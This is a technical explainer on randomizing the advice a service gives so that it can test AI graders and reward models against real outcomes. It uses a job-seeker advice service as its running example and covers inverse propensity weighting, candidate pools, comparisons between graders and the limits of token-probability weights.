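# Choosing the alternative advice to randomize when testing graders against real outcomes

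## Why testing a grader requires giving people different advice

A grader is a learned model that scores pieces of advice. Some graders are reward models, which developers train on human ratings to output a number. Others are language models that apply written criteria to another model's output, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. Graders are much cheaper and faster than human raters, so people who run advice systems use them freely. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a trial of AI advice on health, careers and relationships with 2,302 UK participants. They used graders to sort the conversations by topic, estimate the stakes, and screen every message for harm before a participant saw it.

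Researchers usually check a grader by comparing it with people. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a guide to good practice for language-model judges, lists correlation with human judgment as one of two popular methods, the other being the performance of a model trained on the grader's scores. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites one study in which strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks, and another in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with a human panel. But human judges, like the grader, only read the advice and do not find out whether it worked. A stricter test compares the grader with outcomes, meaning what later happens to the people advised, measured independently of any grader. The difficulty with this test is that an outcome exists only for advice that somebody received.

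### A service for job seekers

For example, a warehouse worker might ask a job-advice service what to do next. She has been out of work for four months in a town with few vacancies. She and her situation are the context, written x. The system in use tells her to apply in related occupations as well, which is the deployed advice. The outcome is whether she gets an interview within 30 days. A grader gives a higher score to telephoning former employers to ask about openings. The people running the service want to know whether that ranking is right.

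Plausible advice of this kind often has a smaller effect than one would guess. *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (Crépon, Frot and Gaillac, 2026) reports an experiment on 52,465 people registered with France Travail, the French public employment service. Some received a suggestion of related occupations. Others, classed by a prediction model as pessimistic about their prospects, received encouragement to search harder and aim for better pay. A control group received neither. Among pessimists in the control group, 40.7% found work within twelve months. The encouragement raised that share by 2.2 percentage points and the suggested occupations raised it by 1.8, though the second effect was only marginally significant. Among optimists who were already using the service's platform, the suggested occupations raised applications to posted vacancies by 11%, but optimists as a group were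 no more likely to find a job. A grader that had learned to reward advice for generating applications would have overrated the suggestions given to optimists.

### What a log of one piece of advice leaves out

Suppose the service has a log of 10,000 past cases, and its advisor always gives the same advice in the same context. In 3,000 cases, the grader scores the deployed advice highest, and 600 of those people got an interview. In the other 7,000, the grader scores some alternative higher, and nobody received that alternative. If the service had always followed the grader, 600 of the 10,000 people (6%) would have got an interview if the alternatives had always failed, and 7,600 (76%) if they had always succeeded. The log is consistent with any share from 6% to 76%, and a log ten times as long with the same proportions would leave that range just as wide.

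Off-policy evaluation is the field that estimates how one decision rule would have performed from data collected under another. Its literature treats a deterministic log as a different kind of problem from having too little data. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) calls the usual weighting method "unidentified rather than merely noisy" on such a log. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026) give a small example with six possible rankings of three items, of which the system in use always shows one. For the other five, calculating the estimator's weight would require dividing by zero. In practice the estimator counts their missing outcomes as zero, which biases its estimate downward. On the job seekers' log it would return 6%, the bottom of the interval. Tanaka and colleagues'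 remedy relies on randomness in which items people click in a displayed list, so it can't be used for a service that gives each person a single piece of advice.

Correlating the grader's scores for the deployed advice with the interviews that followed doesn't measure within-context agreement, which is how well the grader orders alternatives for the same person. The correlation can come entirely from the grader telling easy contexts from hard ones. For example, a nurse in a city short of nurses will probably get an interview whatever she is told, so a grader that gives high scores to any advice for nurses will look accurate. Comparing people who received different advice under the advisor's own rules has a similar flaw. If the advisor suggests related occupations mainly where vacancies are scarce, the people who receive that advice will get fewer interviews because there are fewer vacancies.

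Another option is to train a model to predict the missing outcomes. Tanaka and colleagues note that this approach can be badly biased when the model is wrong, and here the model would in effect be another grader that has not been tested on the cases in question. A final option is to drop the 7,000 cases. *DOLCE* (2025), a paper on estimation under failures of this kind, points out that dropping cases typically changes the population to which the answer applies. Here, it would leave only the people for whom the grader and the advisor agree.

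### Overlap and explored cases

The log lacks overlap. A policy is any rule that assigns advice to contexts. Overlap, also called positivity or support, holds when every piece of advice that the policy under test would choose had a chance of being served. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) calls this condition weak overlap and distinguishes it from a strong version, in which every available option has a chance in every context. Weak overlap is enough to test one particular policy, while strong overlap lets the same data test any policy over those options, including one devised after the data were collected.

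Some systems meet the condition more easily than others. *Breaking Determinism* (2025) contrasts recommender systems, where operators often add a little random exploration or shuffle the order of items, with advertising auctions, where the highest bidder always wins and the other advertisements have no chance of appearing.

An advice service can obtain overlap by randomizing the advice in a small share of its cases, say 5%, and giving everyone else the deployed advice as before. In each of these explored cases, the service assembles a candidate pool, a finite set of pieces of advice that it could serve to this person, then draws one at random and shows it to her. It records the context, the whole pool, the advice she received, each candidate's probability of being drawn (its serving probability, or propensity), and, 30 days later, whether she got an interview. The service should also pick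 the explored cases at random, since otherwise the results describe only the kind of person it tends to pick.

The service sets the probability of giving each piece of advice, so nobody has to estimate it afterwards. The random draw also cannot depend on anything about the person beyond the recorded context, so the candidate advice does not go disproportionately to people who were about to get an interview anyway.

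A more direct design would randomize people among graders. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) describes two French field experiments of roughly this form, in which researchers assigned 18,947 and then 30,973 job seekers to different algorithms for recommending vacancies. One arm of the later experiment used the employment service's own score, which left 15.4% of job seekers without a recommended vacancy. This ruled out comparisons over the full sample. Such an experiment tests scoring rules that the researchers chose beforehand, whereas drawing advice at random from a pool, with recorded probabilities, also makes it possible to test a grader built later, provided the pool contains the advice it would choose.

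### Weighting the outcomes

The standard calculation is inverse propensity weighting, which goes back to work on survey sampling by Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson in 1952. Let person i have context xᵢ, receive advice aᵢ, and have outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for an interview and 0 otherwise. Let p(a|x) be the serving probability of advice a in context x, and π(a|x) the probability that the policy under test would choose it. Over N explored cases the estimated value of the policy is

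$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{p(a_i\mid x_i)}\,y_i$$

The pool-restricted policy "serve this grader's top pick from the pool" always serves the candidate that the grader scores highest. For this policy, π is 1 for the top pick and 0 for every other candidate. So a case counts only if the person happened to receive the top pick, and it then has weight 1/p.

In the eight invented cases below, the pool holds three candidates. The deployed advice, to widen the search, has a serving probability of 0.5. The two alternatives, to phone former employers and to tailor each application, have 0.25 each.

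| Case | Grader's top pick | Advice received | Serving probability | Interview | Weight | Weight × outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Telephone | Telephone | 0.25 | Yes | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | Telephone | Widen | 0.5 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Tailor | Telephone | 0.25 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Widen | Widen | 0.5 | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | Tailor | Widen | 0.5 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | Telephone | Tailor | 0.25 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
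| 7 | Widen | Widen | 0.5 | No | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | Telephone | Tailor | 0.25 | No | 0 | 0 |

The last column sums to 6, so the estimated value of following the grader is 6/8, or 75%. The estimate for always giving the deployed advice uses cases 2, 4, 5 and 7, each with weight 2. Of these, only case 4 led to an interview, so the estimate is 2/8, or 25%. Evaluating a different grader would use the same eight rows with different weights.

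The weights correct for how likely the draw was to produce each candidate. A person who received a top pick that had a one-in-four chance counts as four people like her, because on average three of the four would have received something else. Averaged over many repetitions, the estimate equals the policy's true value as long as overlap holds. Overlap fails where the draw can never produce the advice the policy would give. The expected estimate is then too low by the interviews that advice would have produced, as the bias formula in Douglas and colleagues shows.

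The estimate is right on average, but with only eight people it can be far off. If the person in case 1 had not got her interview, the estimate for the grader would have dropped from 75% to 25%. Small serving probabilities make this worse because they produce large weights. Choosing the best probabilities is a separate design problem.

### What the comparison measures

Each person receives one piece of advice, so if the warehouse worker telephones her old employers and gets an interview, nobody can observe whether widening her search would have got her one too. The data can therefore show only that people who received one kind of advice did better on average than similar people who received another, not that the grader ranked the possible pieces of advice correctly for her. The averages also depend on what Douglas and colleagues call consistency, the assumption that a person's outcome depends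 only on the advice she herself received. This may not fully hold for job seekers, since two of them can compete for the same interview. The effect is probably slight when the explored share is small, but a service operating in one town should consider it.

The comparison measures the effect of giving advice, whether or not the person follows it. In the French trial, people assigned to a recommendation could decline to see it, and about 63% of the pessimists and 66% of the optimists accepted. Crépon and colleagues still count everyone in the arm they were randomly assigned to. If assignment had no effect on those who declined, the 2.2-point effect of the encouragement among pessimists corresponds to about 3.5 points among those who saw it (2.2 divided by 0.63).

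Comparing only the people who followed each piece of advice would undo the randomization, because those who follow demanding advice are likely to be more energetic or more hopeful than those who don't. Reports of following advice are also a poor substitute for outcomes. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, 75.6% of participants who had an advice conversation later reported following the advice (64.8% among those who discussed careers), but their well-being showed no lasting gain over that of a control group who had chatted about hobbies.

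This is the right quantity for a service to measure, because a service decides what to say but can't control what people do next. It also affects what counts as a good grader. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with a bad justification. Two pieces of advice that recommend the same step can thus have different effects because one explains it better. A grader that correctly scores how well advice would work if carried out may still misjudge which advice would work better for the people who receive it.

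### How many people a comparison needs

Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, gives a rule of thumb that is easy to remember. To detect a true difference d between two group averages, each group needs about

$$n=\frac{16\,s^2}{d^2}$$

people, where s² is the variance of the outcome. The 16 is specific to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, in a two-sided test at the 5% level. It arises because the true difference then has to be about 2.84 standard errors, and the squared standard error of a difference between two groups of n is 2s²/n. For a yes-or-no outcome s² is q(1 − q), where q is the average of the two rates.

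Suppose the deployed advice leads to interviews for 20% of people and an alternative leads to interviews for 25%. Then q is 0.225, s² is about 0.174, and each candidate needs about 1,100 people. Three equally likely candidates need about 3,350 explored cases, or 67,000 cases in all if the service explores 5% of them. If the alternative leads to interviews for only 22%, each candidate needs about 6,600 people, and the service needs close to 400,000 cases.

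Large trials face the same limit. Crépon and colleagues used three wordings of each recommendation, leaving roughly 2,300 pessimists per wording. By Lehr's rule, the smallest difference in re-employment that two groups of that size can reliably detect is about 4 percentage points, nearly twice the effect of the encouragement itself. The main results pool the wordings. The rule is rough, as Lehr says, and assumes groups of equal size. If the service writes a new pool of advice for each person, no text recurs, so n has to be the number of people who received, say, a given grader's top pick.

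With numbers like these, a service can test only a few candidate pieces of advice per person, and these can come from three main sources. The service can have each grader score a larger set of advice and add the grader's top pick to the pool. It can ask a language model to write advice that takes different approaches to the person's problem. Or it can alter the deployed advice, for instance by removing a step or urging it more or less strongly.

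## Which claims about a grader a pool can test

Someone who calls a grader accurate may mean that its top pick leads to better outcomes than the deployed advice, that its picks do better than another grader's, that it ranks all the candidates in the right order, or that its scores predict outcome levels, such as the share of people who get an interview. One of these claims can be true of a grader while another is false, and testing each one requires different advice in the candidate pool.

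| Claim | What the pool must contain |
|---|---|
| The grader's top pick beats the deployed advice | The top pick and the deployed advice |
| Grader G's picks beat grader H's | Both graders' picks, wherever they differ |
| The grader orders all candidates correctly | Every candidate that the claim covers |
| The grader's scores predict outcome levels | Advice from across the range of scores that the claim covers |

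A service considering replacing its deployed advice with a grader's top picks only needs to compare those two. It has to state the set the grader picks from, because the grader's top pick from three pieces of advice will usually differ from its top pick from fifty. To test a claim about the top pick from fifty, the pool must include that pick but can leave out the other 49. The pool can also leave out the deployed advice if the service chooses its explored cases at random and measures outcomes the same way for everyone, because the ordinary cases then show how people fare with that advice.

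To choose between two graders, the service needs only their picks in the pool. It could then learn that G's picks beat H's, but not whether either grader's picks improve on what it does now.

A claim about the whole order is harder to test. If the same few texts recur across many similar people, the service can estimate an interview rate for each text and compare the order of the rates with the grader's. If a model writes new advice for each person, no text recurs, and the service can only compare the average outcomes of people who received the candidate the grader ranked first, second, and so on. A correct order would make these averages fall steadily from the first rank to the last, but an incorrect order can produce the same pattern if its mistakes in different contexts cancel out.

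A grader predicts levels if, for example, 24% of people who receive advice it scores at 0.24 get an interview. A log of the deployed advice can test this, but only for that advice. A grader could pass this test and still be useless for choosing between a person's candidate pieces of advice, because it could give them all the same score, equal to the average interview rate in her context.

### How far the claims come apart

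*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measures several of these properties for one judge. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores across all responses, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. The judge picked the best response for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for random choice, and its picks captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would bring over random selection. Most of the variation in scores was between prompts (74% for the judge, 81% for the reference scores), so a judge could achieve a fairly good overall correlation by recognising which prompts tend to get good answers. The reference scores are not outcomes, and the gap between the two correlations may be different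 for advice.

A grader's levels can also get worse while its order stays the same. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves their order unchanged but alters every comparison with other prompts. They took six reward models and subtracted from each score the model's average score for other responses to the same prompt. They then kept the top-scoring 30% of responses from a large mixed set. Human ratings of the kept responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4, although the order within each prompt had not changed. Such a shift is harmless to a service that only chooses advice for the person in front of it, but a service that uses the scores to decide who should see a human counsellor would have to test the levels.

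*Causal Scoring* (Fernández-Loría, 2022) distinguishes three interpretations of scores that help decide whom to treat. A score may give the size of an effect, the order of effects, or only whether an effect exceeds some threshold, and the two weaker interpretations are plausible in more settings. Similarly, the claim that a grader's top pick beats the deployed advice does not depend on the grader's other rankings, so it is usually the easiest claim to test and the one that bears most directly on what the service should do.

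### The pool-restricted policy and its estimator

Let Cᵢ be the pool in case i, and let t_G(xᵢ, Cᵢ) be grader G's top pick from it, which is what G's pool-restricted policy serves. The weighted estimate of the policy's value over N explored cases is

$$\hat V_G=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\mathbf 1\{a_i=t_G(x_i,C_i)\}}{p(a_i\mid x_i,C_i)}\,y_i$$

The numerator is 1 if the person received G's top pick and 0 otherwise. The calculation is the same as before, but it now shows the pool explicitly because G's top pick depends on which candidates are in it. For the same reason, the service can test a grader built later only if it saved every candidate in every pool.

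The estimator also needs a rule for ties. Landesberg's judge used only about 20 distinct scores, and in 99% of cases the highest-scoring response shared its score with at least one other. If m candidates tie for first place, the natural rule is to choose among them at random, which replaces the 1 in the numerator with 1/m for each tied candidate. The service should fix the rule before seeing the outcomes, so that no one can break ties in a grader's favour.

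Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, used an early version of this method at Yahoo. It assumes a log in which the site drew each displayed article uniformly at random from a pool. To evaluate a new selection rule, they kept the logged visits in which the rule would have chosen the article the visitor saw, and averaged the clicks. With K articles in the pool, this keeps about one visit in K. The method is equivalent to weighting each matching visit by K, except that it divides the clicks by the actual number of visits kept instead of the expected number. The results agreed well with live tests of several algorithms. Articles entered and left the pool over time, which their theory does not cover, but they found the method stable in practice, which is some reassurance for an advice service whose pool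 changes from person to person.

A changing pool affects what the estimate means, because the estimate is an average over both the contexts and the pools that the service happened to build. If the service starts writing its candidates differently, the value of G's pool-restricted policy will change, even if G stays the same.

### Two graders differ only where their picks differ

Let μ(x, a) be the average outcome when people in context x receive advice a, and write t_G and t_H for the two graders' picks from the same pool. The difference between the values of their policies is

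$$V_G-V_H=\mathbb E\big[\mu(x,t_G)-\mu(x,t_H)\big]$$

Wherever the graders pick the same candidate, the two terms are equal and cancel. Only the other contexts remain:

$$V_G-V_H=\Pr(t_G\neq t_H)\;\mathbb E\big[\mu(x,t_G)-\mu(x,t_H)\,\big|\,t_G\neq t_H\big]$$

The difference between G's policy and H's policy is the share of contexts in which the graders disagree, multiplied by the average advantage of G's pick in those contexts. If G and H disagree in 10% of contexts, and G's picks do 4 percentage points better there, then G's policy is 0.4 percentage points better overall.

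Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024), in *Δ-OPE*, estimate such a difference directly from a single randomized log:

$$\hat V_G-\hat V_H=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\mathbf 1\{a_i=t_G\}-\mathbf 1\{a_i=t_H\}}{p(a_i\mid x_i,C_i)}\,y_i$$

A case has weight zero if G and H would have picked the same candidate. Otherwise, its weight is +1/p if the person received G's pick, −1/p if she received H's pick, and zero if she received neither.

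This can save many cases. In the example, suppose that where the graders disagree, 24% of people get an interview with G's pick and 20% with H's, and that the overall rate is about 22%. A trial that assigned everyone at random to G or H would have to detect a difference of 0.4 percentage points between the two groups, which by Lehr's rule takes about 172,000 people per group. Comparing outcomes only where the graders disagree takes about 1,700 people per pick. If the service draws only between the two picks, that requires around 34,000 explored cases, a tenth of the trial's total.

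The difference in value between two policies can be easier to estimate than the value of one. Jeunen and Ustimenko show that the estimated difference has a lower variance than the estimate for G alone when the variance of H's estimate is less than twice the covariance of the two estimates. With three equally likely candidates and interview rates around 22%, this holds when the graders agree in more than about 54% of contexts. Two graders trained on similar ratings might well agree that often.

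The overlap condition is also weaker for a comparison. *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing* (Gupta and Maji, 2026) requires a positive serving probability only for options that the two policies choose with different probabilities. If G and H would both give someone the same advice, leaving that advice out of the pool doesn't bias the comparison between them, though it does bias the estimate for each.

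Gupta and Maji derive the serving probabilities that make the estimated difference most precise. Each option's probability is proportional to how much the two policies differ on it, multiplied by how unpredictable its outcome is. In simulations, the fullest version of their design matched the accuracy of an evenly split trial with 39% to 51% as much traffic. But a service that adopted the exact optimum would never serve a candidate that neither grader picks, so it would learn nothing about how well the graders order those candidates, and its data could be poor for testing a third grader.

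### An example with four candidates

Suppose the service has four pieces of advice for people like the warehouse worker, and that their true interview rates are as follows.

| Advice | True interview rate | Rank by G | Rank by H |
|---|---|---|---|
| e: telephone former employers | 0.24 | 1 | 3 |
| h: tailor each application | 0.22 | 3 | 1 |
| d: apply in related occupations as well (deployed) | 0.20 | 2 | 2 |
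| f: post a CV on a job site | 0.18 | 4 | 4 |

G ranks the best advice first but wrongly ranks the deployed advice above tailoring. H ranks the second-best advice first and the best advice third. How they compare depends on the pool. The figures below are true values with no sampling error, so more data would not change them.

| Pool | G's pick | H's pick | G's value minus H's |
|---|---|---|---|
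| d, f | d | d | 0 |
| d, e | e | d | +0.04 |
| d, h | d | h | −0.02 |
| d, e, h | e | h | +0.02 |

The pool {d, f} cannot separate the graders, because both would serve d. With {d, e}, G wins by 4 points, but the advice H rates highest is missing, so H falls back on the deployed advice. With {d, h}, G falls back in the same way and loses by 2 points. Each result is correct for its pool, so a person who wanted G to win could get that result by choosing {d, e}, without tampering with any outcomes.

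Only {d, e, h} contains both graders' favourites, and there G leads by 2 points. Adding f wouldn't change that lead, since neither grader would pick it. This comparison is fairer than the one in {d, e}, but it needs more people. By Lehr's rule, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 7,100 people per pick, compared with about 1,700 for the 4-point difference in {d, e}.

The same pools also lead to different conclusions about whether a grader improves on the deployed advice. In {d, e, h}, G's pick beats the deployed advice by 4 points and H's pick beats it by 2, so using either grader would be an improvement. In {d, h}, G picks the deployed advice itself, so G's measured improvement is zero, and would be zero even if e led to interviews for everyone.

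For the claim about order, one can count the pairs of candidates that each grader ranks correctly. The pool {d, e, h} has three pairs. G correctly ranks e above both h and d but puts h and d in the wrong order, so it gets 2 of 3. H correctly ranks only h above d, so it gets 1 of 3. Adding f creates three more pairs, and both graders get all of them right because both put f last. G now has 5 of 6 and H has 4 of 6. Neither grader has changed, and each would still serve the same candidate, yet both look more accurate and the gap between them has halved from 33 percentage points to 17. Weak candidates affect correlations in a similar way, which needs separate treatment.

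Counting pairs also measures something different from checking top picks. G makes a mistake in this pool but still picks the best candidate. If a service uses only the top pick, mistakes lower in the order don't affect its output. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, reports both kinds of score and calls best-of-N accuracy the stricter one, since a grader fails an item if it places even one alternative above the preferred response.

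### When the preferred advice is not in the pool

Now suppose the service uses the pool {d, h} for everyone. Given all four pieces of advice, G would choose e in 40% of contexts and d in the other 60%. For simplicity, assume that each piece of advice has the same interview rate in every context. The true value of following G is then 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.24 = 21.6%, slightly better than the deployed advice at 20%.

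The weighted estimate for this unrestricted policy will be about 12%, which makes G appear far worse than the deployed advice even though it is better. Nobody received e, so the 40% of contexts where G prefers it contribute nothing to the sum, and the estimate is too low by 0.4 × 0.24, or 9.6 points. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove that the bias always has this form.

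The effect of counting missing advice as zero depends on the service's arbitrary choice of how to record outcomes. If it recorded 0 for an interview and −1 for none, zero would be the best possible result, and the estimate for G would be −0.48, equivalent to an interview rate of 52%. Sachdeva and colleagues saw this in their experiments, where the ordinary weighting method performed much worse when rewards ran from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1.

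More data will not remove this bias, but Douglas and colleagues find that some bias can be worth accepting. In their simulations with 100,000 possible recommendations and only 1,000 observations, recommending only the 181 items with the highest predicted rewards gave a lower total error than the methods they tried that could recommend any item. But the policy they were evaluating chose among 200 highly rated items, so the restriction excluded little of what it would recommend. In a comparison of graders, the bias is larger for whichever grader has more of the advice it rates highest outside the pool, which could easily reverse the result.

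Sachdeva and colleagues also give a way to detect the problem. The expected average weight, plus the share of the policy's choices that nobody could have received, always equals 1. In the example, the average weight for the unrestricted policy would be about 0.6, because nobody could have received 40% of its choices. A service that records its pools can also count how often G's favourite is absent. The weight check does not measure whether a pool is any good. A pool-restricted policy always has its pick in the pool, so its average weight should be close to 1 even if all the candidates are terrible. If that average is far from 1 in a large sample, the recorded probabilities are probably wrong.

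In the example, G's pool-restricted policy serves d to everyone, because G ranks d above h. Its estimated value is 20%, which is correct for that policy. This estimate measures how well G chooses when e is not on offer, which is the relevant measure unless the live system can recommend e.

### Remedies and what they assume

Sachdeva and colleagues compare three ways to handle missing options. They wanted to learn a good policy from an incomplete log, not to test a grader, and that goal affects which of the three looks best.

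The first remedy restricts the policy to options that the log could have contained. If a policy spreads its choices over several options, the paper sets the probability of each missing one to zero and scales up the others. This fails for a rule that always serves a single top pick, because when that pick is missing there is nothing to scale up. The service must then choose using the grader's scores for the remaining candidates, which gives the pool-restricted policy. The remedy makes no assumption about how well the missing advice would have worked, but applying the result to a live system requires assuming that the system will choose from pools built in the same way. If the goal is a good policy, the pool must also contain good advice.

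**Extrapolating the rewards.** A service can instead fill in an outcome for the missing advice. The augmented estimate takes a predicted outcome for each missing option, multiplies it by the probability that the policy would choose that option, and adds the result to the usual weighted sum. The cautious version assumes the worst possible outcome. When outcomes are recorded as 0 and 1, the worst outcome is 0 and adds nothing, so the estimate is the same as with ordinary weighting, and the 12% in the example can be read as a lower bound. The other version trains a regression model on the observed outcomes and assumes that its predictions hold for advice that nobody received. Any bias is the average error of those predictions, weighted by how often the policy would choose the missing advice.

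Using G's own scores for this would be circular. If G predicted an interview rate of 30% for e, the estimate for G would be 0.12 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 24%. Its apparent 4-point advantage over the deployed advice would then depend on the prediction the service set out to test. A separate model avoids this circularity, but it is also an untested grader.

**Restricting the policies.** The last remedy leaves the log unchanged and considers only policies that rarely choose missing options, in at most a share κ of cases. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the weighted estimate can then be too low by at most κ. This remedy works only if a bias of that size is tolerable and, when the goal is to find a good policy, if a good one remains. For the effects here, κ would have to be very small, because even a κ of 5% allows a bias larger than the 2-point difference between G and H. The rule would also exclude the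 graders whose advice differs most from what the service has tried, which may be the ones it most wants to know about.

Sachdeva and colleagues tested the methods on logs they simulated from an image-classification dataset and a set of credit-card records. Restricting the policies did well on both, as did a method that combines weighting with regression. Restricting the actions did poorly, probably because it often removed the best option. When they gave the regression model fewer input features, the methods that relied on it became much less accurate, while restricting the policies worked as well as before. They recommend restricting the policies.

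Restricting the actions looks better for testing graders than it did in their experiments. There, it couldn't find good options outside the log, but a test of graders doesn't need to find them. The restricted test gives an unbiased answer to a narrower question, which the service can broaden by adding better advice to the pool.

One can also report a range, like the 6% to 76% for the job seekers' log. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) splits a policy's value into a part that the data can identify and a part that they cannot, and puts bounds on the second part. With no further assumptions, the value of following G is between 12% and 52%. The bounds tighten if one assumes that average outcomes differ only slightly between similar contexts. Suppose 24% of people who received e in some neighbouring towns got an interview, and the rate here is within 5 points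 of that. The range then narrows to between 19.6% and 23.6%. It still includes the 20% that the deployed advice achieves, so it doesn't settle whether G is an improvement. Narrowing the range this way also requires data from people who received e.

That requirement matters a great deal when a language model writes new advice for each person. Each text is then a new action, and *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) notes that existing remedies, including those of Sachdeva and colleagues, cannot handle entirely new actions. A regression model can still predict a new text's outcome from similar texts, but the data provide no direct check on the prediction.

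The remaining option is to collect the missing outcomes. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that uses the existing log for the options it covers and explores only the others. An advice service can do much the same by adding e to the pool in its next explored cases, provided it can record the probability of serving each text. The old data on d and h remain useful for comparing those two. To compare them with e, the service should keep serving both in some of the new cases, because the job market may have changed since the earlier ones.

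## Giving generated text a known probability of being served

The examples so far have used a few fixed pieces of advice, but a language model can write new advice for each person. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Multiplying the tokens' probabilities gives the probability of the whole text. Because this probability is tiny and hard to compute accurately, it would work badly for a service to skip the pool, have the model write one piece of advice, record the text's probability as its serving probability, and weight the outcomes as before.

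### Why the model's own randomness is a poor substitute

If a piece of advice has 100 tokens and the model gave each one a probability of 0.7, the whole text had a probability of about 3 in 10 quadrillion. The service would almost never serve the same text twice. A grader's top pick is also undefined without a finite set to pick from. If it were defined as the highest-scoring text the model could write, nobody could find it, because the space of possible responses is far too large to enumerate (*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, 2026). The model would also almost never write that text by chance, so no one would have an outcome for it.

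Weighting can still compare two language models in principle, because only the ratio of the probabilities they give a text matters. But that ratio is also a product over tokens. For a 100-token text, the weight is about 14,000 if the model under test gives every token a probability 10% higher than the logging model did, and about 1/38,000 if every probability is 10% lower. A few texts can therefore determine the whole estimate.

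Token probabilities contain errors. Computers round intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on the software and on what else the chip is processing. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the probabilities that a text-generation program and a training program computed for the same text with the same model. The differences were small on average, but a few tokens' probabilities differed by a factor of nearly 2.7. *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes tokens whose probability was above 0.4 when the model drew them but about 0.01 when another program recomputed it. One such token would make the text's weight wrong by a factor of about 40. The other tokens in the same text differed by about 0.001.

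Even a single program can give different token probabilities for the same input. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same questions through four models several times, changing only the other questions that the chip was processing at the same time. Token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. Fu and colleagues expect longer answers to be affected more.

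Careful logging removes some of the errors. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) lists several avoidable ones. Many systems discard unlikely tokens before each draw but report the probabilities from before the discarding. Splitting a saved text into tokens again can also produce different tokens. A service can fix the denominator of the weight by recording the probabilities it actually used and saving the original tokens, but someone still has to compute the numerator, the probability that a different model would have written the same text.

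### A test on 4,961 prompts

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tried this kind of weighting on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Five policies answered every prompt. The logging policy was Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The others were a clone of it (the same model and instructions with a different random seed), the same model with changed instructions, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a policy that gave deliberately unhelpful answers. The weighted estimates for each policy used only the logging policy's responses.

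The clone shows how accurate the computed probabilities were. Its true probabilities are identical to the logging policy's, so every weight should be 1. A standard measure of how far weights are from equal is the effective sample size,

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i W_i\right)^2}{\sum_i W_i^2}$$

where Wᵢ is the weight of response i. It equals the number of responses when all the weights are equal, and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. For the clone it was 26% of the sample instead of 100%. For the three policies that really differed it was between 0.4% and 0.7%, equivalent to 20 to 35 responses out of 4,961.

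Landesberg and Narayan then smoothed the weights, which raised the effective sample size above 80% for every policy. Smoothing did not fix the estimates, although they had expected it to. They measured how often each method put a pair of policies in the right order, which random guessing would do half the time.

| Method | Pairs of policies in the right order |
|---|---|
| Ordinary weights, rescaled to average 1 | 38% |
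| Smoothed weights | 47% |
| Direct method | 94% |

The direct method has each policy write new responses, scores them with a cheap judge, and converts those scores to the reference scale using a small sample of responses that have both judge and reference scores. It uses no weights. The 94% figure is for a version that also accounts for response length.

The reference labels in this study came from GPT-5, not from users' outcomes, so the 94% measures how well one language model's adjusted scores reproduce another's. GPT-5 can label a newly written response within seconds. An advice service can't get interview results that way, so the direct method would be another way of predicting missing outcomes with an untested grader. Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking the conversion on 50 to 200 labels from each new policy. If the labels were interviews, the service would have to serve the new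 advice to get them. An interview rate of 20% measured on 200 people also has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, which is too large to detect the effects that matter here. Landesberg and Narayan's results on the unsmoothed weights are more relevant to an advice service, because those weights don't depend on the labels.

### The coverage bound

Landesberg and Narayan explain the failure partly by a lower limit on the standard error of any such weighted estimate. Let T be a set of responses that are typical of the policy under test, α the probability that this policy produces a response in T, and β the probability that the logging policy does. With n logged responses,

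$$\mathrm{SE}\;\ge\;\frac{\sigma_T\,\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta n}}\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$$

Here σ_T² is the smallest variance of the outcome for any context and response in T. The term χ² measures how differently the two policies distribute their responses within T, and is zero if the distributions are identical. The estimate is imprecise if the logging policy rarely produces the kind of response that the tested policy usually produces, or if it produces that kind but tends to produce different examples of it.

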